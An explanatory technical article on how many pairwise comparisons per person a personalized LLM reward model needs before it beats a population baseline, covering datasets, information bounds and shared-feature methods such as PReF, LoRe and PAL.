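# How many comparisons per person a personalized preference model needs

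## What is being predicted, and what it is compared with

A personalized preference model predicts which of two answers a particular person will prefer, using choices that the person made earlier. Most current work on such models concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which can answer one question in many acceptable ways. People differ in how long they want an answer to be and whether they like jokes in it. In the usual training method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers pool many people's choices and train the chatbot toward whatever the pool favors, ignoring these differences. A personalized model instead predicts one person's preferences, and one person supplies very little data. The number of choices it needs before it beats a model of the average person depends heavily on whose choices it predicts and on what the experimenter compares it with.

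### Comparisons and scores

A comparison is one judgment by one person that one of two answers to the same prompt (the text the person sends to the chatbot) is better. People can make comparisons quickly and without being able to explain their taste. But a comparison doesn't include a reason, and *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) points out that a choice alone leaves it unclear whether the person chose an answer for its content or its presentation.

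A reward model converts comparisons into scores. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number r, and the answer with the higher number is the one it predicts the person will prefer. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If answer A scores 1.5 and answer B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the predicted probability that the person picks A is sigmoid(1), or about 73%. A gap of 0 gives 50% and a gap of 3 gives 95%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, and a single score has no meaning on its own. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model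 gave the observed choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the person picked A and 1.31 if the person picked B.

### One model for everyone

The population baseline is a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons, without information about who made each one. It predicts the same choice for every person. In effect it estimates the average opinion, so it predicts many people's choices poorly on questions where opinion is divided.

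*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer answer A and 49% prefer answer B. If a system that cannot tell people apart always gives A, 49% of people get the answer they don't prefer every time. If it gives A and B in proportion to their support, everyone gets the answer they don't prefer about half the time. More data does not help, because even a million more comparisons would only confirm the 51%, which is a score gap of 0.04 in the Bradley-Terry model.

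Suppose instead that the system learns who is asking before it chooses. If each person always picks the same side on this question, accuracy rises from 51% to 100%. If people pick their favored side only 80% of the time, the best single choice for everyone is right 50.6% of the time, and the best personal choice is right 80% of the time. Barreto and colleagues show that the personal choice can never do worse on average if the system knows each person's probability of picking each side. The difficulty is that the system has to estimate these probabilities from a few comparisons.

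The possible gain from personalization also shrinks as people agree more. On a question that splits people 95 to 5, the baseline is already right for 95% of them. When everyone agrees, there is nothing to gain, and a personalized model may need more training data than a non-personalized one to reach the same accuracy.

### The learning curve and its reference lines

Experimenters test a personalized model by splitting one person's comparisons into two parts. The model adapts to the first part, the adaptation comparisons, and then predicts the person's choices in the second, the held-out comparisons. Per-person accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons that the model predicts correctly. The learning curve plots this accuracy, usually averaged over many people, against the number of adaptation comparisons.

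Three horizontal lines make the curve easier to interpret. The lowest is chance, which is 50% when there are two answers. The population baseline is usually above chance, and it is flat because it does not use the new person's comparisons. The top line is the ceiling, the highest accuracy any model could reach given that people do not always repeat their own choices. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, call the gap between the baseline and a person's own consistency the room for personalization.

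The break-even number is the number of adaptation comparisons at which the curve first rises above the population baseline. The curve starts at chance for a model that learns only from one person's comparisons, but it can start close to the baseline for a model that begins with what many people's preferences have in common. That second kind of model may still dip below the baseline if it overfits to noise in the person's first few choices. Even when the break-even number is low, the gain can be small. For example, a curve may cross the baseline after five comparisons and then stay one point above it.

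The choice of baseline matters as much as the curve. Some studies use a ready-made reward model, trained on other people's comparisons for other purposes. Others train one on the same dataset as the personalized model, which is a fairer test because a model can gain a lot of accuracy just by learning the kind of prompts and answers in a dataset. In *One Adapts to Any* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026), the ready-made models reach about 60% accuracy on one human dataset, and the baseline trained on that dataset reaches about 64%. A personalized model with 62% accuracy would therefore look like an improvement only if it were compared with the ready-made models.

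### People in the training data and new people

Every personalized model has shared parts, which it learns from many people, and a small personal part. Barreto and colleagues use the term intra-user generalisation for predicting choices on new prompts by people whose comparisons helped train the shared parts. Inter-user generalisation means predicting the choices of people outside the training data. It is harder because the shared parts may not capture what a new person cares about.

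In *LoRe*, Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) report accuracy separately for people in the training data (seen) and new people (unseen), then vary the number of adaptation comparisons from new people to draw a learning curve. Only the learning curve gives a break-even number. A model can score well on people in the training data because it has memorized them, and still be of little use for anyone else. Recommender-system engineers call serving a person with little or no data the cold start.

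A strict test uses new prompts as well as new people. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) adapts the model to new people using their comparisons on prompts from the training data, then tests it on prompts that appear nowhere else.

### Datasets with human raters

Studies in this area repeatedly use three datasets of human choices, and each differs in some way from the case of a chatbot learning its own user's preferences.

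PRISM comes closest. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) paid 1,500 English-speaking people, born in 75 countries, to talk with 21 language models. They asked each person to hold six conversations: two about anything, two about something that reflected their values and two about something controversial where they live. Up to four models answered the opening prompt, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software stored as a score from 1 to 100. In later turns, the participant rated two answers from the model that had scored highest at the start.

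PRISM participants scored answers with sliders, and researchers later turned those scores into comparisons. Four scored answers make six pairs, but all six come from only four ratings, so the number of comparisons overstates the number of separate judgments.

Researchers also filter PRISM differently. Cai and colleagues and Bose and colleagues drop people with fewer than six conversations and keep most of the rest. In the study by Bose and colleagues, each new person has about four adaptation comparisons on average. Ryan and colleagues filter much more strictly. They require at least five pairs per person, drop pairs with close scores, use a language model to select prompts where taste could matter, and keep only pairs on which five automatic judges disagree. This removes the easy cases, so accuracy on this version of PRISM is a poor guide to accuracy on the other.

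Chatbot Arena-Personalized was made with the same filter. Its source is Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, read answers from two unnamed models and vote for one. These are real comparisons on people's own prompts. But the 33,000 conversations in the source came from 13,383 people, an average of fewer than three each, and only 131 people remained after filtering.

Reddit TL;DR, by contrast, has few people and thousands of comparisons from each. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) hired labelers to read Reddit posts and choose the better of two short summaries. They wanted one standard of quality, so they trained the labelers to agree with the researchers, gave them regular feedback and dismissed the weakest performers. Even so, labelers agreed with each other only about 72% of the time. The remaining disagreement may come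 as much from carelessness or difficulty as from taste, and a personalized model can learn only taste and any steady habits. TL;DR is useful for drawing long learning curves with human data, but poor for estimating how much people differ when nobody has told them what to value.

### Datasets with simulated raters

A simulated rater is a formula or model that supplies comparisons in place of a person. It costs little and can judge every pair in a dataset without fatigue. The experimenter also knows its true preferences, which nobody knows for a real person.

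The simplest simulated raters judge answers by a single criterion. They are built from UltraFeedback, a collection of prompts with four answers each. The language model GPT-4 scored each answer for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction-following, without human raters (*Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, 2025). In *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024) turned each criterion into a rater that always prefers the answer with the higher score on it. Their UF-P-2 dataset has two kinds of rater, one for helpfulness and one for honesty, and UF-P-4 has four, one per criterion.

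*CoPL* (2025) explains that both sets leave out the pairs on which all raters agree. The two kinds of rater in UF-P-2 therefore disagree on every remaining pair. Any fixed choice matches the preference of exactly one kind, so with equal numbers of each, the population baseline cannot score above 50%, and its line coincides with the chance line. A personalized model beats this baseline as soon as it learns anything. Each "new person" in these sets is also a copy of a rater type the model was trained on.

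Barreto and colleagues kept the prompts and answers from UltraFeedback but replaced the judgments with those of simulated raters. They defined 13 measurable traits of an answer, including its length, its number of adverbs and its use of synonyms for words in the prompt. Each rater likes or dislikes each trait, so there are 2^13 = 8,192 possible raters. A rater scores an answer by adding the traits they like and subtracting the ones they dislike, then prefers the answer with the higher score. The experimenters control how uniform or divided the population is by changing the probability that raters like a trait.

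P-SOUPS, which Joel Jang and colleagues published in 2023, builds each rater by choosing one of two opposite settings on each of three dimensions: expertise, informativeness and style. A language model wrote the answers under instructions to follow different combinations of these settings, so the two answers in a pair differ on the same dimensions as the raters.

The Attributes data of Shenfeld and colleagues is built in a similar way, but with role-play instead of a formula. It uses seven attributes, such as length, formality and humor, each with two directions. Each rater prefers one direction on each of two attributes. There are 21 possible pairs of attributes and four combinations of directions for each pair, which gives 84 raters. For each rater, the researchers told the language model GPT-4o which two kinds of answer to prefer and had it judge the same 100 pairs of answers. They showed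 every pair in both orders and averaged the results, since the order can affect a model's choice. The paper also reports results on PRISM, but GPT-4o played the participants in those experiments from their written profiles, so those results belong with the simulated ones.

*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2025) has the least obvious raters. It contains 10,402 prompts with eight good answers each, all scored by ten existing reward models. Each rater is a mixture of these models, and its score for an answer is a weighted sum of their ten scores. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which gives random shares that add up to one. A small value of the distribution's parameter puts nearly all of a rater's weight on one reward model, so raters differ sharply. Raising it spreads the weight and makes raters more alike. Bose and colleagues form each comparison from a rater's highest-scored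 and lowest-scored answers, so the choices are much clearer than those a person usually faces. Zollo and colleagues say explicitly that the raters are not meant to be faithful copies of people.

| Dataset | Who chooses | Number of raters | Comparisons from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, version of Cai and colleagues | Paid participants | 1,287 | From about 6 conversations |
| PRISM, version of Ryan and colleagues | Paid participants | 723 | Median 22 |
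| Chatbot Arena-Personalized | Website visitors | 131 | Median 7 |
| Reddit TL;DR | Hired labelers | 40 | About 3,750 |
| UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 | One GPT-4 score | 2 and 4 types | As many as needed |
| UltraFeedback with 13 traits | A formula | 8,192 possible, 500 held out for testing | As many as needed |
| P-SOUPS, version of Dong and colleagues | Combinations of traits | 6 | About 53,000 in all |
| Attributes | GPT-4o in a role | 84 | 100 |
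| PersonalLLM, version of Bose and colleagues | Mixtures of reward models | 2,000 | 45 in training, 9 if new |

Datasets differ even more in how much their raters disagree than in how many raters they have. Dong and colleagues took the majority choice on each pair and counted how often it matched each rater's choice. It matched 81% to 87% of the time for five TL;DR labelers, but only 51% to 59% for the P-SOUPS raters, barely above the 50% expected by chance. In their version of PersonalLLM, where eight reward models serve directly as raters, the range was 33% to 93%. A personalized method therefore has far more room to improve on the majority choice on P-SOUPS than on TL;DR. Raters that follow a formula also never contradict themselves, so the highest possible accuracy in predicting their choices is 100%.

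### Accuracy, AUC and win rate

Studies report success using three measures. Accuracy is the easiest to interpret. Cai and colleagues compute it for each person and then average over people, so someone with five test comparisons counts as much as someone with five thousand. Pooling all comparisons would let the most active people dominate the result.

Shenfeld and colleagues use AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUC is the probability that the model gives the first answer a higher predicted chance in a pair where the person chose it than in a pair where the person chose the second answer. As with accuracy, guessing scores 50% and perfect prediction 100%, but the values in between aren't comparable with accuracy, because AUC also depends on how sure the model is when it is wrong. A model that is right on 70% of comparisons has an AUC of 70% if it is equally sure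 every time, but 91% if all its errors fall on pairs where it gives the two answers nearly equal chances.

Win rate is how often a judge prefers a new answer, written or selected using the personalized model, to a default answer. The judge may be a person or, more often, a language model playing the part of a person. A win rate of 50% means the personalized answers are no better than the default. The result depends on how good the default is, who judges, and how many candidate answers the personalized model could choose from. Barreto and colleagues adapted a reward model with 30 comparisons per simulated rater, then had it and a population baseline each pick the best answer from the same pool. The adapted model's win rate rose as they enlarged the pool toward 40 answers, although the model itself had not changed. No formula converts a win rate into an accuracy, and a break-even number found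 with one measure need not hold for another.

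## How much one comparison reveals about a person

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so it can give a model at most one bit of information about a person. Suppose raters come in N equally common types, each rater always picks the answer their type prefers, and the model already knows what every type prefers. The most useful comparison splits the types in half, because either choice then rules out half of them and yields the full bit. Three such comparisons narrow eight types to one. In general, identifying a rater's type takes at least log2(N) comparisons, the number of halvings that reduce N to one.

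### Counting the types in a simulator

This limit applies directly to simulated raters, because the experimenter decided how many types exist. The last column of the table covers raters who pick their type's answer only 80% of the time. Each comparison with such a rater yields at most 0.28 bits, so the minimum number of comparisons is about 3.6 times as high.

| Simulated raters | Types | Bits | Fewest comparisons, no errors | Fewest comparisons, 20% errors |
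|---|---|---|---|---|
| UF-P-2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| UF-P-4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| P-SOUPS | 6 | 2.6 | 3 | 10 |
| Attributes | 84 | 6.4 | 7 | 23 |
| UltraFeedback with 13 traits | 8,192 | 13 | 13 | 47 |

The bits in the table assume that all types are equally common. For the 13 traits of Barreto and colleagues, that means a rater is as likely to like each trait as to dislike it. The model has less to learn about each person when raters are more alike. If raters like each trait with 90% probability, the average falls from 13 bits to 6.1.

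Most questions yield less than one bit. If three of the four UF-P-4 types prefer one answer and the fourth prefers the other, the choice yields 0.81 bits on average. A question on which 95% of raters agree yields 0.29 bits.

A method can seem to need few comparisons per person when raters fall into very few types. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested their model on a version of Reddit TL;DR that replaces the labelers' judgments with a rule about length. Most raters prefer the longer summary and a minority prefer the shorter one, so the model had to learn only one bit about each new rater. After ten comparisons from each new rater, it predicted 91.6% of their choices, compared with 92.8% for raters in the training data.

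Scores rose more slowly on the Attributes data, which has 6.4 bits. The method of Shenfeld and colleagues scored 77% after five answers, 83% after ten and 85% after twenty. (They call these figures AUC in the text and win rates in the table's caption.) Most of the improvement came by the tenth answer, soon after the minimum of seven. This is consistent with the bit count but doesn't prove that the bit count determined how quickly scores rose, since the model also had to learn its features from data and GPT-4o is not a perfectly consistent rater.

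A model can make good predictions about a rater before it has fully identified them. With ten adaptation comparisons, the model of Barreto and colleagues correctly predicted about 70% of new raters' choices, even though a full description of a rater can take 13 bits and each comparison gives at most one. Knowing a few of a rater's traits helps on many pairs. However, the number of comparisons after which accuracy levels off for simulated raters depends partly on how many types of rater the experimenter included, and nobody knows how many types there are among real people.

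### Information about personal weights

Real people do not come from a known list of types, and they sometimes contradict themselves. Many personalized models therefore describe a person by d numbers, the personal weights. Each weight is the value that the person places on one shared feature of an answer, such as its length or formality. (How a model learns these features is the subject of the next section.) If x1 to xd are the differences between answers A and B on the d features, the score gap is

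gap = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd

and the person picks A with probability p = sigmoid(gap).

A choice is informative about the weights if changing them would noticeably change p. The slope of the sigmoid, p(1 − p), is 0.25 when p is 50%, 0.09 when p is 90% and 0.01 when p is 99%. If the person was almost certain to pick A, seeing them do so reveals almost nothing about the weights.

Statisticians measure this with Fisher information. Its inverse is approximately the variance of the best estimate, so twice the information means half the variance. One comparison contributes p(1 − p)·xj² to the information about weight j. Suppose the feature differences have unit length, meaning that their squares add up to one, and point in every direction equally often. Then xj² averages 1/d. With choices near 50/50, each comparison contributes

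1/4 × 1/d = 1/(4d)

to the information about each weight. Shenfeld and colleagues use the same quantity, added up over past comparisons, to choose the next question. After n comparisons the information per weight is n/(4d), and the variance of the estimate is about 4d/n. The cost of describing people in more detail is visible here: with twice as many weights, the same precision on each takes twice as many comparisons.

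### When one person's data match the average

A model that ignores the person's choices can still use the population's average weights as its estimate. If people's weights vary around that average with variance t², the average is wrong by t² per weight in expected squared error. The estimate from personal data alone is wrong by 4d/n. The two are equally good when

n = k = 4d/t²

Shenfeld and colleagues simulated PRISM participants with 40 comparisons each and found little benefit from more than six features, so d = 6 is a reasonable example. If t = 1, k is 24 comparisons. Halving the differences between people, to t = 0.5, quadruples k to 96. On a pair of answers between which the average person is indifferent, someone whose score gap is one standard deviation from the average picks their favored answer 73% of the time if t = 1 and 62% if t = 0.5.

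A model does not have to choose between the two estimates. The best combination weighs each by its information, which gives the personal estimate a share of n/(n + k) and the population average a share of k/(n + k). The population average therefore counts for as much as k comparisons from the person. The expected squared error of the combination is

t² × k/(n + k)

so a fraction k/(n + k) of the original error remains. Removing half of it takes k comparisons, removing 80% takes 4k and removing 90% takes 9k. With d = 6 and t = 1, those are 24, 96 and 216 comparisons. With t = 0.5 they are 96, 384 and 864.

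After one comparison, the combination is on average slightly better than the population average. That comparison removes 4% of the squared error if t = 1 and 1% if t = 0.5. In theory, a model that learns from one person alone breaks even after about k comparisons, while a model that combines the two sources correctly breaks even after one. A study that reports a low break-even number may have shown only that its method starts from a good average.

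Combining them correctly requires knowing how much people vary. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026) tested several ways of doing so on simulated students. Each student, played by a language model, asked 24 questions and chose between two answers to each, written in two of six teaching styles. Showing random styles causes some avoidable loss, and a method's score is the percentage of that loss it removes over the whole session. Random styles score 0, and 100 is out of reach in practice.

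| Method | Eight written profiles | 350 students with mixed traits | 350 students with mixed traits and quirks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ranking of styles for everyone | 17 | 32 | 34 |
| Each student's own choices only | 30 | 27 | 28 |
| Own choices plus a learned average | 23 | 37 | 38 |
| Own choices plus a learned average and spread | 48 | 44 | 46 |

Personal data alone did better than pooled data on the eight profiles and worse on the other two groups. The formula for k would produce this pattern if the eight profiles lie further from their average than members of the other groups do from theirs. But the method with one ranking also ignores the question, so it makes weak use of the pooled data. On the eight profiles, adding a learned average scored lower than using each student's choices alone. Puech and colleagues suggest that it pulled students toward an average that fitted them poorly.

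Their own method, in the bottom row, also learns how people spread around the average. When they replaced that spread with a single tight type, the avoidable loss rose by 9% to 30% across the three groups. In a separate numerical simulation where users had nothing in common, the method did 13% worse than learning from each user alone, until the researchers added a check that switches off the shared information when it doesn't help. The method gained most when users formed a few types and least when their weights formed a continuous normal distribution, as bit counting would suggest.

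### Why accuracy can flatten sooner

Experimenters usually measure accuracy rather than squared error in the weights. Accuracy depends only on whether the predicted score gap has the right sign, so doubling every weight leaves it unchanged. If the true gap is 2, the person picks the favored answer 88% of the time, and a model that estimates the gap as 1.4 is just as accurate as one that gets it right. Errors change the sign mainly when the true gap is small, and then they lower accuracy only slightly. With a true gap of 0.2, the person picks the favored answer 55% of the time, so predicting the other one lowers accuracy on that pair from 55% to 45%.

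The effect is easiest to calculate when the average person is indifferent on every pair, so the population baseline is at chance. If gaps are normally distributed and not too large, the gain in accuracy is roughly proportional to the correlation between predicted and true gaps. That correlation is the square root of n/(n + k), so it rises faster at first than n/(n + k) does.

| Comparisons | Squared error removed | Share of possible accuracy gain, baseline at chance | Share of possible accuracy gain, strong shared taste |
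|---|---|---|---|
| k/3 | 25% | 50% | 28% |
| k | 50% | 71% | 54% |
| 4k | 80% | 89% | 82% |
| 9k | 90% | 95% | 91% |

In the last column, the population's average score gaps are as large as the typical person's departure from them. The baseline is therefore already right on many pairs, and accuracy improves at almost the same pace as the squared error. So accuracy flattens early mainly in datasets where the baseline starts at chance, such as UF-P-2. For people who share most of their tastes, the same method's accuracy would rise more gradually.

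The gains can also be small in absolute terms. With the baseline at chance and t = 1, even a model with the exact weights would predict only 67.5% of choices correctly, because the person is often close to indifferent. After 24 comparisons with d = 6, accuracy would be about 62%. With t = 0.5, the highest possible accuracy is about 60%, and accuracy after 96 comparisons is about 57%.

Two theoretical papers support the distinction between knowing the weights and predicting well. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, note that having few pairs near 50/50 improves the known guarantees for classification error, but not those for error in the weights. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) shows that the required data grows only with log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerated loss from choosing worse answers, if and only if the users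 meet a certain diversity condition. Under that condition, cutting the loss tenfold adds a fixed amount of data, whereas cutting the error in the weights tenfold takes 100 times as much data in the noisy model above.

### Where the calculation fails

The value k = 24 assumes that choices are near 50/50. With t = 1, many choices are not, and the average slope of the sigmoid is about 0.21, which raises k to 29 even if the average person is indifferent in every comparison. If every choice were 90/10, k would be 2.8 times its value at 50/50. Pairs made from the answers a rater scored best and worst, as in one version of PersonalLLM, tend to produce lopsided choices like these.

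Scaling the feature differences between answers to unit length is a choice of units, but it hides the effect of their size. If the answers in each pair differ twice as much on every feature, each comparison carries four times the information, as long as the choices stay near 50/50. It also matters which features differ. If no pair differs in humor, the comparisons can't show whether the person likes jokes, however many there are. If long answers are always formal, the comparisons can show whether the person likes answers that are both long and formal, but not how much they like each quality separately.

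The calculation also treats every comparison as independent, but the six pairs from four PRISM ratings are not. Four answers can be ranked in only 24 orders, so the six pairs together yield at most 4.6 bits.

The variance of 4d/n is an approximation for large n, and it can be far too low when there are few comparisons. Suppose one set of weights explains all of a person's first few choices. Doubling those weights makes the same choices even more probable, so the best-fitting weights grow without limit. Penalizing large weights or starting from a population average prevents this. Without either correction, a model that learns from one person alone may need many more than k comparisons to break even.

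The largest assumption is that the d features capture everything the person cares about. If they don't, part of the error remains no matter how many comparisons the person supplies.

### Published bounds

Theorems about similar problems confirm the main dependence on d. Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, ask how many comparisons determine a person's complete ranking of n items. Without further assumptions, 100 items have so many possible rankings that identifying one takes at least 525 comparisons. Jamieson and Nowak assume that each item has a known position in a space of d dimensions, and that the person ranks items by their distance from one point in it. With 100 items in two dimensions, only about 12 million rankings are then possible, and the minimum falls to 24 comparisons. In general, the minimum grows like 2d·log2(n).

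Choosing each question based on the earlier answers can achieve that minimum on average, up to a constant factor. Random questions require far more comparisons. In the two-dimensional example, about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs are needed for even a 50% chance of determining the exact ranking. A chatbot does not need a complete ranking, though, and most of the extra comparisons determine the order of items that the person likes almost equally.

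Chen and colleagues prove a bound on prediction error, which is closer to what a personalized model needs. They describe each person as a mixture of K prototypes, or typical sets of preferences, so the number of comparisons a new person must supply grows with K. An earlier bound, for people in the training data and without prototypes, grew with the number of dimensions the language model uses to represent text, which is usually far larger than K. The new bound has a second part that shrinks only as more people are added to the training data, however many comparisons the new person supplies. It also measures error relative to the best model that uses K prototypes, so it does not guarantee accurate predictions for a person whose tastes are not a mixture of those prototypes.

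Noise in a person's comparisons affects how fast the estimate of their preferences improves. *As you like it* (Massimino and Davenport, 2018) studies the ideal-point model, which represents a person by the position of their perfect answer and scores other answers by how close they are to it. In this model, too much humor can be as bad as too little, which is impossible when each feature has a single fixed weight. The paper assumes that item positions are known and that items are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Without noise, locating a person to within a distance ε takes a number of comparisons roughly proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of dimensions, so halving ε takes about twice as many comparisons. Under the paper's guarantee for noisy comparisons, halving ε takes about four times as many.

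Hsu and Mazumdar connect the two cases in logistic regression, the statistical method that estimates personal weights once the features are known. They assume normally distributed feature differences and a weight vector of length one, and they use a number β for the typical size of the score gaps. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the number of comparisons needed for an error of ε in the weights is

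- d/(β²ε²) if β is below about 1, so that choices are very noisy
- d/(βε²) if β is between about 1 and 1/ε
- d/ε if β is above about 1/ε, so that choices are nearly consistent

When the average person is indifferent, β plays the same role as t. Setting ε to 1 in the formula for very noisy choices gives d/t², which is k without its factor of 4. The d/ε case applies to raters that follow a formula and never err. Estimates of their weights therefore improve faster with each added comparison than estimates for a person who often wavers, even if both have the same number of weights.

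None of these bounds gives a usable number of questions for a product. For example, Massimino and Davenport prove that in six dimensions, no fixed set of fewer than 44 comparisons can locate every possible person to within a tenth of the radius of the region that contains everyone. Their proof shows that almost 700,000 comparisons are enough, with 95% probability. The number needed is between these two, and the gap comes mostly from loose constants in the proof. Such bounds reliably show how the number grows with d and ε, but the worked values of k are a better guide to its size.

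Repeating a question may not remove noise either. Jamieson and Nowak show that if errors are independent and occur 20% of the time, taking the majority answer to repeated questions restores the correct ranking with a moderate number of extra questions. But one person may give the same mistaken answer every time, and then no algorithm can guarantee the exact ranking. They tested a method designed for this case on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals sound. When they used all the judgments to position the signals in two dimensions, the positions still contradicted 23% of the judgments. Their method used 14.5% of the pairs and contradicted 31%. Using every remaining pair could have reduced that error by about eight percentage points. The other 23 points came from inconsistent judgments or from qualities of sound that two dimensions leave out.

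## Learning shared features first, then a few weights per person

The calculations in the previous section assumed the shared features were known, but nobody has a complete list of what people value in an answer. The most common solution is to learn the features from many people's comparisons, then use a new person's comparisons only to set that person's weights. Computing the features may take billions of parameters, but most experiments use fewer than 50 weights per person.

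### The four steps

The score is the weighted sum from the previous section, except that a neural network now computes the features. For person h, prompt x and answer y,

r_h(x, y) = w_h · φ(x, y)

where φ (phi) is the list of d features and w_h is the person's list of d weights. The dot means that the model multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Researchers build and use such a model in four steps:

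1. Collect comparisons from many raters and record who made each one. An anonymous number for each rater is enough.
2. Train the features and all the raters' weights together.
3. Freeze the features.
4. Fit a new person's weights to their adaptation comparisons.

For the second step, Barreto and colleagues took a language model with about two billion parameters and replaced its final layer with one that outputs d numbers instead of a single score. Training then minimizes

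loss = −Σ log sigmoid(w_h · [φ(x, chosen answer) − φ(x, rejected answer)])

where the sum runs over all the comparisons. The penalty is the same as for the population baseline, but the score gap now depends on who made the choice. Suppose the model has learned two features, and answer A is 1 higher than answer B on one and 1 lower on the other. For a person with weights of 1 and 0.5, the gap is 0.5, and the model predicts a 62% chance of choosing A. For a person with weights of 0.2 and 1.2, the gap is −1 and the chance is 27%.

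Fitting a new person's weights minimizes the same loss with the features held fixed. This is ordinary logistic regression, whose loss is convex, so an optimizer can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Training the features is harder because the model multiplies two unknowns, the features and the weights. The loss then has many local minima, so the result can depend on where training starts.

Different sets of features and weights can also give the same predictions. Doubling every feature and halving every weight changes no predictions, and neither does blending the features into new combinations and adjusting the weights to match. A learned feature therefore may not correspond to a property that has a name. Shenfeld and colleagues found the main directions in which their learned features varied, then showed GPT-4 the answers at both ends of each direction and asked for a label. The labels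 included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to attributes the researchers had given their simulated raters.

### Four versions of the method

The reward-feature model of Barreto and colleagues is the simplest version of this approach. Its weights can take any value, positive or negative, and training starts from the language model's ordinary parameters.

Shenfeld and colleagues use the same formula in PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), but they choose the starting point more carefully. They arrange the training choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of answers. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to find a few row patterns and column patterns whose products come closest to reproducing the table. They use the row patterns as the raters' starting weights and train the network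 to match the column patterns, then refine both the weights and the network with the loss above. They also penalize large weights. Results varied more between training runs when they left out either the decomposition or the penalty. Results for new raters were especially unstable without the decomposition.

This starting point requires many raters to judge the same pairs. PRISM participants wrote their own prompts, so their comparisons don't overlap. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o simulate the participants and collected judgments from 50 of these simulated participants on each pair. The roughly 110,000 comparisons filled only 3% of the table.

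LoRe, the method of Bose and colleagues, requires each person's weights to be nonnegative and add up to one. A weight on length can't be negative, so LoRe needs one feature that rises with length and another that falls with it to cover both people who like long answers and people who like short ones. But the constraints also keep the weights from growing without limit when a person's first few choices all fit the same pattern.

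LoRe also learns much simpler features. A ready-made reward model turns each answer into 4,096 numbers, and LoRe learns only a linear map from those numbers to its features. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) describes each feature as a direction in the space of these numbers, and a person's taste as a combination of the directions. With ten features and 1,000 raters, LoRe trains about 51,000 parameters, while the version of PAL that Bose and colleagues tested trains 2.4 million. But if the ready-made model doesn't represent a difference between two answers, LoRe can't use it.

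PAL, by Chen and colleagues, combines the ideal-point model with the prototypes described in the previous section. Each person's ideal point is a mixture of the K prototypes, and the K shares serve as the personal weights. As in LoRe, they can't be negative and must add up to one. In a second version of PAL, the ideal point also depends on the prompt. Bose and colleagues show that this version is a special case of the weighted sum above.

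| Method | Personal weights | Starting point | Main protection against overfitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-feature model | Any value | Pretrained language model | Limited number of features |
| PReF | Any value | Decomposition of the table of choices | Penalty on large weights |
| LoRe | Not negative, sum to one | Fixed output of a reward model | Restricted weights, few shared parameters |
| PAL | Not negative, sum to one | Random prototypes and weights | Restricted weights, limited number of prototypes |

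PReF's penalty pulls a new person's weights toward zero, where every prediction is 50/50. The best combination in the previous section pulled them toward the population average instead, which is why it could break even after one comparison. Chen and colleagues point out that the average of the training raters' weights can be used for a new person who has made no comparisons yet. Cai and colleagues train the starting weights instead of averaging them, a method the next section explains.

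### How many raters the features need

The features must suit people who had no part in training them, so the number of training raters matters as well as the number of comparisons. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound that separates the two. Suppose m raters make n comparisons each, and the loss is scaled to lie between 0 and 1. For a given model, the bound limits the gap between the average loss on the training comparisons and the average loss over the whole population. With probability at least 1 − δ, the gap is no larger than

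(1/(3m)) × [g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))], where g = ln(2/δ)

V_within measures how much the loss varies from one comparison to the next for the same rater. V_between measures how much the average loss varies from one rater to another. Extra comparisons from the same raters reduce only the V_within part, so they can't bring the bound to zero. Adding raters shrinks the bound toward zero in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of raters.

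The table gives the bound for made-up but plausible values: V_within is 0.04, V_between is 0.01 and the probability is 95%.

| Raters | Comparisons from each | Total comparisons | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 6,000 | 0.062 |
| 60 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.061 |
| 600 | 10 | 6,000 | 0.015 |
| 6,000 | 1 | 6,000 | 0.008 |

Collecting unlimited comparisons from the same 60 raters barely changes the bound, while spreading the original 6,000 comparisons over 600 raters cuts it by three-quarters. For any fixed number of comparisons, the bound is lowest when each one comes from a different rater.

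That advice can't be applied literally to a model with personal weights. If each rater makes one comparison and the weights are unrestricted, the model can fit every choice by adjusting the weights, whatever its features are, so it learns nothing about which features matter. Barreto and colleagues extend the theory to new people by treating the fitting of weights as part of the model. Each training rater then has to supply enough comparisons to fit their weights, plus at least one more to test them. In practice, this means spreading the budget across many raters while collecting at least that many comparisons from each.

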